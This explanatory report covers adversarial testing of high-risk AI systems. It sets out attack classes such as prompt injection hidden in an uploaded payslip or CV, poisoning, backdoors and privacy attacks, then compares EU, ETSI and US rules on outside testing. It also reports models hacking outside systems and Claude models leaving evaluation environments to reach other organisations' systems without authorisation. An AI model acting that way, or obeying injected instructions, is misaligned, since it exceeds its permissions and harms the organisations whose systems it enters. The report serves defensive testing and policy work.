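# Adversarial testing of high-risk AI systems: what to test, how often, and when to rely on third-party reports

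## What adversarial testing and third-party attestation are

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI system, with permission, to find ways it fails. Many practitioners call it red teaming, after the military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. It matters most for high-risk AI systems, whose failure could seriously harm people's safety, rights or livelihood. These include programs that rank job applicants, help decide on loans or read medical scans, as well as the most capable general-purpose models, though legal definitions of "high-risk" vary.

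An organisation that buys such a system can rarely test all of it, so it has to rely on test reports, certificates and attestations from others. An attestation is a formal statement by an outside party that a stated subject met stated criteria on a date or over a period. Adversarial testing shows what a system does when somebody tries to break it, whereas many attestations cover the safeguards a company operates, and many certificates cover how it manages its work. A buyer who overlooks this difference may assume that a product is safe because the company is well run.

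### Neighbouring kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop the most capable models, describes adversarial testing as a structured effort to bypass a model's safeguards and elicit harmful behaviour, using methods a real attacker might choose. This description suits a chatbot with rules about what it may discuss. A credit-scoring model has no such rules, so testers look for inputs that flip a decision or outputs that reveal information about the people in the training data.

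A benchmark evaluation puts a fixed set of questions to a model and reports a score, usually an average. An adversarial tester instead searches for an input that causes a failure, and changes approach whenever an attempt fails. A loan model could score 98% on a benchmark and still approve every application that contains some odd phrase, and the benchmark would reveal this only if the phrase was in its question set. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a run of failed attacks shows only that these testers found nothing in the time they had. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that current evaluations may underestimate weaknesses that people with more time, more resources or better luck could exploit.

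Penetration testing is the older practice of breaking into ordinary software through its logins, servers and networks. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) separates the risks that AI agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication and memory management, from those that come from the machine-learning model itself. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction and leave attacks on the hosting platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. The distinction is convenient for writing contracts, but a single attack can exploit both kinds of weakness. For example, a misleading sentence in a document may fool the model, and an overly broad database permission may then let the attacker steal data.

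Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would go further and treat all red teaming as part of ordinary software testing, where engineers have four decades of experience. They also define red teaming more narrowly than most, as evaluation by a third party, which would exclude a developer's own attack team.

In an audit of procedures, the auditor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records to learn whether an organisation does what it has committed to doing, but does not attack the system. The Frontier Model Forum describes several related kinds of checks for AI models. In replication, an outsider re-runs the developer's own tests. In a methodology review, the outsider assesses whether a test measures the right thing, for instance whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge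 of microbiology. In a holistic review, the outsider follows the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. These reviews can expose a bad test or a weak argument. But documents describe a system as its designers intended it, and the Forum concedes that reviewers who never interact with the system will not match dedicated attackers at finding new vulnerabilities.

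### A bank and its suppliers

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) describes an agent system as typically at least one generative model and surrounding software that gives it tools for taking actions. The document uses "super intelligence" where earlier US guidance used "AI". Suppose a bank buys an agent to assist with loans. The agent reads an applicant's messages and payslips, looks up the bank's lending rules and the applicant's account history, drafts an assessment for a loan officer, and can email the applicant to ask for missing papers. A software vendor wrote the agent, which uses another company's language model over the internet.

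The model company and the vendor are both developers, each of its own part of the system. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system. An outside tester or auditor that any of them hires is a third-party assessor. A relying party is anyone who bases a decision on someone else's report. The vendor was a relying party when it chose the model, and the bank is one when it signs the purchase contract.

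Such splits are common. Vassilev and colleagues note that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application, more so in generative AI than in older kinds of AI. A flaw in one widely used model can therefore reach many products, and each product adds its own openings for attack. Because the work is split, no single party in the example can test everything.

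| Layer | Who can test it with full access | What the bank can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Language model: parameters, training data, safety training | The model company, or an assessor it admits | Send queries and observe the answers, within the terms of service |
| Agent software: standing instructions, tools, filters | The vendor, or an assessor it admits | Attack it from outside, as an applicant or loan officer would |
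| Bank's own part: lending rules, customer records, permissions | The bank, or an assessor it hires | Test all of it |
| Ordinary infrastructure: servers, logins, networks | Each company, for its own | Order a penetration test of its own systems |

The bank sees the least of the model but the most of the finished combination. The vendor presumably tested the agent with invented customers and a dummy mailbox. The agent first gets access to real account histories and a working mailbox at the bank, where a mistake that was harmless in the vendor's tests may be a data breach.

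### The classes of attack

NIST's taxonomy gives testers a common vocabulary for the attacks they should try. Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive systems, which output a label or a score, from generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. They then sort attacks by the attacker's goal. The first three goals below apply to both kinds of system, and the last applies only to generative systems.

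- In an availability breakdown, the attacker keeps other people from getting timely service, for example with inputs that consume excessive computation or with training data so corrupt that the model becomes useless.
- In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as a favourable assessment for a bad loan.
- In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information about the training data, about the model itself, or about the records that the model can look up.
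- In misuse enablement, the attacker gets past restrictions that the owner placed on the system's use; a prompt that does this is a jailbreak.

Several named attacks serve these goals. Evasion alters an input at the time of use so that the model misjudges it. Poisoning happens earlier and tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that has no effect until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Among the privacy attacks, membership inference works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Model inversion, which NIST classifies under data reconstruction, recovers the content of such records, and property inference recovers facts about the training population as a whole. Model extraction yields information about the model's design and parameters, sometimes enough to build a working imitation. Prompt injection makes a language model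 follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It is indirect when the instructions are in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads.

The taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they can change. Some control part of the training data, with or without its labels. Others control the model's parameters, the learning algorithm's source code, the inputs at the time of use, or the outside documents that a generative system uses while it runs. The most limited attackers have only query access, which means they can only send inputs and see the outputs.

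Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the system's answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. They still recommend analysing white-box attacks, including adaptive attacks tailored to the defence in place, because these show how a system performs in the worst case. An attacker who extracts a copy of a model through black-box queries can also study the copy to develop attacks on the original that would otherwise have required inside knowledge.

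An applicant at the bank has query access and also uploads payslips, and so controls a document that the agent will read. A line in that file addressed to the agent would be an indirect prompt injection. Such attacks are possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw that Vassilev and colleagues liken to the one behind decades of database attacks. The applicant cannot change the model's parameters, but a dishonest data supplier to the model company might be able to do so by poisoning the data, and the bank would be unlikely to notice.

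The 2025 edition is still the final version. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

### Test reports, attestations and certificates

A plain test report describes how a system behaved under attack. The testers state which version they attacked, what access they had, what they tried and how often they succeeded. The natural measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack achieved its stated goal. A test report need not include a judgement about whether the result is good enough.

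An attestation adds a judgement against criteria. It usually covers controls, the safeguards that an organisation operates, such as restrictions on who may change the agent's instructions, staff reviews of the logs and prompt removal of a departing employee's access. SOC 2 reports, which many software vendors give their customers, are attestations of this kind. In certification, a certifying body decides that a product or organisation meets a standard, and the decision is valid for a fixed time. The best-known example for AI is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that covers whether the organisation identifies its AI risks, assigns responsibility for them and corrects problems.

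These pairings are customary but not required. An assessor could attest to the result of an attack exercise, and some certificates cover products, so a reader has to check a document's stated subject rather than its title. For example, the bank's vendor might hold a management certificate and a clean attestation about access rights, and pass on a report in which the model company's testers failed to obtain weapons advice. All three documents may be accurate, and the agent may still follow instructions written in a payslip.

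### Why a passed test ages

Vassilev and colleagues caution that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at a particular moment. A passing result can stay valid for some time when the software in use is the same program that was tested. For the bank's agent, several things make a passing result less reliable.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a system is safe, because language models commonly choose their words partly at random and the same attack may succeed an hour later. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts on average, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.99 to the tenth power). A fraudster who tries it three hundred times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

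Spring and Bawa object that ordinary software was never so predictable either. Software flaws in the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths, and the fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on the order in which operations happened to finish. In 2021, a flaw in the web server NGINX could let an attacker take over the whole machine by changing one or a few bytes of network traffic. They also cite Rice's theorem, according to which no general method can settle non-trivial questions about what an arbitrary program will do. They are right that randomness alone does not set AI apart from other software. The stronger reason to expect AI tests to become outdated quickly is that so much about a system changes after the test, and so many people can change it.

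The model company may retrain or replace the model while the vendor's code stays unchanged. The vendor may reword the standing instructions to make the agent friendlier. The bank may connect the agent to the payment system, so that an injection that could previously only spoil a draft can now move money. After any of these routine changes, the old report no longer accurately describes the system.

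Attackers improve even if the system doesn't change. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning published between 2021 and July 2024. They contrast the field with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and the only evidence for most defences is how well they have worked so far.

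*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no fixed defence can be complete, adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the filters that block forbidden prompts. The argument uses statements of the form "every program that prints this forbidden prompt is longer than n bits". For any n, such a statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. If a sound checker could verify one of these statements, a program could search for the proof and print the prompt it mentions. That program needs only about log n bits plus a constant, so for large n it is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement. A sound checker therefore cannot verify any such statement when n is large.

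Vassilev concludes that some forbidden prompts will evade any filter. This doesn't seem to follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is forbidden. A filter that blocked everything would also let no attack through, though it would be useless. The paper's practical point, that nobody can test every input, is harder to dispute. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten fragments, and current models accept far longer ones.

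NIST (2026) presented the proof in June as support for continuous monitoring and updating. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) argues for updating with a simple construction. The possible attacks are listed as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and the defence after round t covers the first t of them. After every round the defence still misses the next attack on the list, but it eventually covers any particular attack, such as the fortieth, which is covered from round 40 onward. Real attacks do not arrive in a tidy list, and a patch for one may open the way to another. Still, in this model a test is useful mainly because it supplies the next update, and a defence that stops receiving updates keeps the gaps it had when it last passed a test.

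## Which AI systems must be tested, and which need an outside tester

Most public rules on AI sort systems into tiers by the harm they could do, with heavier duties for higher tiers. Lawmakers have often required testing but have been much slower to require that someone outside the company do it.

### The European Union's tiers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and defines a high-risk tier. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in the Act's Annex III, a list that includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, for which product law already requires an outside assessment.

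The Act has separate tiers for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" also have safety duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models.

| Kind of system | Testing under the Act | Outside assessor | Duty applies from |
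|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Adversarial testing | Not required by the Act itself | 2 August 2025 |
| Annex III use other than biometrics | Testing before release; resilience to attack | Not required | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system | The same | Required unless the provider fully applies recognised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a regulated product | The same | Usually required, through product law | 2 August 2028 |

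The bank's loan agent would be high-risk because it helps assess whether individuals are creditworthy, even if it only drafts and a loan officer decides. The Act exempts Annex III systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks unless they profile people, and judging someone's finances from payslips and account history is profiling. The vendor is the "provider", the Act's word for whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name. The model company has its own duties if its model is above the threshold.

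### Which attacks the Act covers

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before release, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The tests must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. These include Article 15's requirement that the system be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

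Article 15 lists what the provider's defences must address, "where appropriate":

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates ready-made components that the developer uses in training;
- adversarial examples, or model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks, a broad term that would cover membership inference, model inversion and model extraction;
- flaws in the model itself.

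The list does not include prompt injection. The closest category is adversarial examples, but it is a loose fit because an agent that obeys an instruction in a payslip is doing what it was trained to do. The general duty of resilience would cover the attack in any case.

Articles 9 and 15 seem to require adversarial testing, although neither uses the term. Article 9 calls for tests that show compliance, so a description of the provider's defences is probably not enough to satisfy Article 15. It is hard to see how a provider could show resilience to attack without attacking the system.

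Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The tests are meant to find and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon. A provider could therefore comply fully without ever testing the model with a misleading payslip. The vendor is responsible for that test under Articles 9 and 15, but those articles do not yet apply to the agent.

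### What applies now

Providers of the largest models have had to test them since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The duties for embedded systems were originally due to start in August 2027.

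The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the revised Article 113 postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 9 and 15. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that, despite this delay, the same law expanded the role of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body.

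PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported, when negotiators reached their deal, that lawmakers wanted the technical standards to be ready before the duties began. That is reasonable, because "resilient" means little until somebody specifies how to measure it. But the delay leaves the bank without this legal backing for more than a year. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that sells an agent in 2026 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to meet Article 15 for it.

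### When the provider may assess itself

Under Article 43, the provider of an Annex III system usually carries out the conformity assessment itself, which is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The provider checks its quality management, examines its technical documentation and confirms that its development process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. This route covers software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers. The CE mark on the loan agent would mean that the vendor had judged its own tests sufficient.

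Biometric systems are the only systems in Annex III that may need an outside assessor. Their providers may assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, including where no such standards or specifications exist, they need a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a national authority. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisor acts as the notified body.

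For AI in regulated products, the requirement for an outside assessor usually comes from product law. Software that reads medical scans, for example, generally belongs to a class of medical device that a notified body must examine before sale. Medical devices needed outside assessment long before the AI Act. A hiring tool doesn't need it, even if it screens a million people.

Even when an outside assessment is compulsory, the assessor might not run any attacks on the system. For biometric systems, the notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. So if the documentation of the provider's attack tests convinces the notified body, it need not repeat them.

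Deployers have lighter duties under the Act. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions, assign people to oversee the agent and monitor how it works, but does not have to run adversarial tests on it before using it. This is a gap, because the bank is the first party able to test the agent with real permissions and records.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify who does the adversarial testing, and an explanatory recital mentions both internal and independent external testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025, is stricter. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

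Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models, and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets.

The commitment has two exceptions. A developer may skip outside evaluators if it can show that its model is at least as safe as another model that has already gone through the full process. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception makes sense when evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers less reason to help end the shortage.

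OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission by other means that it does. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents it has are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. However, the Act does not make an outside test a routine condition of release.

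### ETSI's baseline for every AI system

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard from ETSI, a standards organisation based in France, and has no risk tiers. It covers AI systems, including generative ones, except those that academics build purely for research and will not deploy. Companies adopt it by choice or because a contract requires it.

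In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Developers *shall* ensure that every model, application and system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. System operators, the standard's term for organisations that deploy or maintain a system, *shall* test before deployment, with support from the developers. Both *should* use independent security testers with skills relevant to their systems.

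A company can therefore conform to the standard without hiring an outside tester. ETSI's list of definitions doesn't define an independent tester either, so a buyer who wants one has to define the term in the contract.

The rule for operators is the most useful part for the bank because it fills the gap that the AI Act leaves on the deployer's side. If the vendor refuses to provide a test account, the bank can cite the requirement that developers support the test. Developers and operators that intend to use an already released model must also re-run evaluations on it, so the vendor cannot just adopt the model company's results. A developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve must tell the operators.

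ETSI is less strict about what testers should look for. Developers and operators must analyse threats, but the standard only recommends that they cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. It also recommends that developers check whether outputs would let users reverse-engineer the model or its training data, and that they share test findings with operators. Repeating security testing after a major update is also only a recommendation. An organisation that buys under this standard would do well to write these recommendations into its contracts.

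### The White House Accord

The main federal commitment on outside assessment in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short statement about companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of "controls and audits":

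- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
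- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external assessors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

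Under these terms, the external auditor assesses the company's controls, which could all work as intended even if the model resisted attacks poorly. An auditor might meet the commitment by reading logs and interviewing staff, while an evaluator might meet it by attacking the model for weeks, which would yield very different evidence.

The accord also doesn't define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, since the text sets no qualifications for assessors and no rules on conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope so narrow that the main risks fall outside it. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but readers can confirm the gap in the accord's text.

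In December, the six companies, now with SpaceX in place of xAI, agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will hire an external auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for the controls, so the auditors are due to be hired before the standards for what they audit have to be settled. This could work well if the auditors help to expose weak standards, but it also raises Desai's point about assessors who help to design what they later judge.

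A separate federal scheme, also voluntary, lets the government review frontier models. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged the president to publish the framework behind the scheme. At the time, the public could not judge the scheme's tests.

### State and city laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. A draft of its successor, SB 53, also required annual audits, with a later start date, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in 2025.

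SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure instead. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

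This gives a relying party a statement it can check and hold the developer to, which is more than the accord provides. Much still depends on how California implements the law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports.

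Colorado's law deals with ordinary high-risk uses, such as decisions on jobs, loans and housing. The 2024 version required deployers to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact, but not to hire an outside tester. Legislators first postponed it, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones, and letting people correct their data and request human review. These rights may help an applicant whom a manipulated system has wrongly turned down, but they will not reveal the manipulation beforehand.

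New York City's Local Law 144 requires outside testing for one kind of system, automated tools that employers use to screen candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must have a recent bias audit by an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. This is not an adversarial test, so it could miss a tool that selects every group at the same rate but favours any candidate who hides an instruction in a CV.

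### The dispute over compulsion

Basu recounts that on the day the leaders signed the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Supporters of compulsory outside testing can cite this as an example of a company alone deciding how to handle warnings. An outside tester has less to lose by insisting on a warning. But executives can dismiss an outsider's report too, so a duty to test would do little without a duty to respond to the findings or disclose them.

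Buyers also have a practical reason to favour laws that require testing of the models themselves. No single buyer has enough leverage to demand a thorough test of a widely used model, but every buyer benefits if the law requires one good test. Under a voluntary scheme, the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to stay out.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released, with outside scrutiny that increases with risk. Microsoft argues that these models may have new capabilities and poorly understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that private testers lack. Some caution is warranted because Microsoft sells AI and can afford compliance better than most. But its proposal addresses a weakness in the accord, under which each company selects its own auditor.

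A test before release would still come too late for some failures. Mascellino describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A compulsory scheme for these models would probably also have to cover their use inside the company.

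AISI nevertheless does not want to impose requirements. It wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and it says that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices. This supports the objection that the methods are too immature for law. A statute that prescribed today's tests could leave companies testing against outdated attacks, and buyers might trust a pass more than they should. The EU's postponement shows that the problem is real, since lawmakers wrote the duties years before the standards were ready.

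The objection is much stronger against a fixed pass mark than against outside testing. A law could require a developer to admit a qualified tester and to publish what the tester tried and found, without specifying which attacks to use. Immature methods would make the findings uncertain, but they also make the developer's own tests uncertain, and the public often has only the developer's account of those tests.

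Confidentiality is a harder problem for frontier models than for most products. A tester may see unreleased models, details of safeguards and, if an attack succeeds, dangerous technical information. Each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. The Code of Practice makes information security part of an evaluator's qualifications, which reduces this risk but also shrinks the already small pool of evaluators. Companies may also keep information secret for their own convenience, so a rule that allowed redactions would need to limit them to material that could cause harm.

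Outside testing is hardest for small firms to afford. If an attack test costs $200,000, that is 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with $1 billion in revenue and 10% for a vendor with $2 million. Desai, who wants stricter standards for assessors, also warns that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers and leave gaps across the market. Thresholds such as California's avoid this problem for frontier models, whose developers are large, but they don't help with a hiring tool or loan agent, whose maker may have twenty employees and whose errors may affect many people.

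The US administration prefers to avoid compulsion. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Voluntary agreements can take effect sooner than statutes, and the accord set a deadline for hiring auditors about three months after it was signed. But a signatory can hire a lenient auditor, or let the audit fall behind schedule, without breaking any law.

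The case for mandatory testing therefore seems strongest for frontier models, whose developers can pay for it and whose failures can spread through many products. For a small vendor's loan agent, a more proportionate rule might require the bank to do the testing, since it has the money, the real data and the finished system. ETSI's standard already takes a similar approach by requiring operators to test before deployment.

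## Testing whether a model leaks training data or can be copied

A trained model retains some information about its training data, and its answers reveal something about how it works. Testers use four tests to check for these leaks.

| Test | What the tester starts with | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | A model, plus a person's name or the less sensitive part of their record | A recognisable face, or a correct sensitive detail more often than a good guess would give |
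| Membership inference | A model and a complete record | Identifying training records with very few false alarms |
| Training-data extraction | A generative model and a list of protected texts | Output that matches a protected text exactly or nearly |
| Model copying | A customer's account | A second model that gives the same answers as the original |

### Model inversion

An early model inversion attack used a model that recommends warfarin doses to infer a patient's genetic marker from the patient's other details. In 2015, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, extended the idea to face recognition. Their attacker knew a person's name and tried to reconstruct the person's face using a system that returned names with confidence scores. The researchers then asked paid online workers to pick the person out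 of a line-up using the reconstructed face. For the most vulnerable of three models, workers were right more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled were right almost 95% of the time.

They also attacked decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys, to learn whether a respondent had admitted to an affair. With full access to the trees, the attack had no false positives among people known to be in the training data but was much less precise for everyone else, which suggests that the trees leaked information about the people whose answers they were trained on. Rounding the confidence scores greatly weakened the attacks, but Fredrikson and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

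Recent work on image models suggests that adapting an attack can greatly increase its success rate. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, gave the attacker the model's parameters, a large amount of other data and a generator of realistic faces. A separate classifier judged whether each reconstructed face showed the intended person. On FaceScrub, a standard collection of face photographs, the usual attack succeeded 82.3% of the time against an undefended model and 10.5% against one protected by NegLS, a leading defence. After simple adjustments to the attack, the rates rose to 96.9% and 69.2%.

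The choice of judge also affects the score. For one model, the standard classifier recognised the intended person in 43.0% of the reconstructions, while a classifier trained to rely more on visible facial structure recognised them in 90.1% of the same images. An inversion rate therefore means little unless the report describes the judge and states whether the tester adapted the attack to the defence.

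Two defences kept the rate below 8% on a second collection, CelebA, even against the adapted attacks. But models with these defences identified the right person in only 43% and 54% of ordinary photographs, compared with 85% for the undefended model. Smith and colleagues also found that models more resistant to adversarial examples tended to leak more. A supplier that hardens a face-recognition model against evasion should therefore repeat the inversion test afterwards.

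Keeping a model's parameters secret does not rule out the attack. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) notes that attackers who see only a model's outputs but use generative tools can sometimes get better reconstructions than attackers with full access.

For models that use tabular data, such as credit-scoring models, inversion usually means attribute inference. The attacker knows most of a person's record and tries to fill in a sensitive entry. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) tested this on census and hospital data, where the sensitive entries included marital status and sex. The attacks were right for 61% to 71% of people overall. On one census dataset, accuracy rose to about 82% when the attacks targeted the most vulnerable tenth of the records.

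These figures need a baseline, because an attacker can often guess a sensitive detail without the model. In the same census dataset, an attacker with no access to the model but with outside data closely matching the training data also reached about 82% accuracy on a targeted tenth. With poorly matched data, accuracy was 65%. Kabir and colleagues consider this the fairer comparison, since outsiders rarely have better data. A cautious tester would report both comparisons.

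*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes another baseline, which is to run the same attack on people who were not in the training data. If the attack works equally well on them, the model has learned a general pattern, and the result does not show that the model leaked anyone's record.

Tests for leaks should cover any explanations a system gives for its decisions. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use such explanations, describes experiments on four datasets in which explanations alone revealed attributes such as race or sex better than the model's predictions did. Explanations can leak these attributes even if the developer has removed them from the data, because other features act as proxies. This is a problem for lenders, who often have to tell applicants why they refused a loan.

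With language models, "inversion" often means recovering the hidden prompt behind an answer. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word fragment, and in one case raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%. However, *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports that existing methods cannot reliably reconstruct an input from the output in practice, even for small models. In these attacks, the attacker is trying to recover what somebody typed into the model, such as the loan agent's standing instructions, so extraction is a better test of whether a language model leaks its training data.

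Inversion tests are most useful for face recognition and other biometric systems, where each output label identifies a person, and for models trained on tables with sensitive columns.

### Membership inference

In a membership inference test, the developer gives the tester some records from the training data and some from the same source that it left out of training, and the tester tries to tell them apart. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that the tester flags as training data. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of left-out records that the tester flags as training data.

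Many earlier studies reported average accuracy instead. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed how misleading this can be. A simple attack on an image classifier was 60% accurate overall, but among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training data, it was right only 48% of the time. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 0%. The attack was good at recognising images that were not in the training data, which harms nobody.

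Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random for the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Their average accuracy is the same, but the first attack exposes a few people with certainty, while the second is practically useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They also built an attack, LiRA, that uses comparison models trained with and without the record being tested. At low false-positive rates, it identified about ten times as many training records as earlier attacks.

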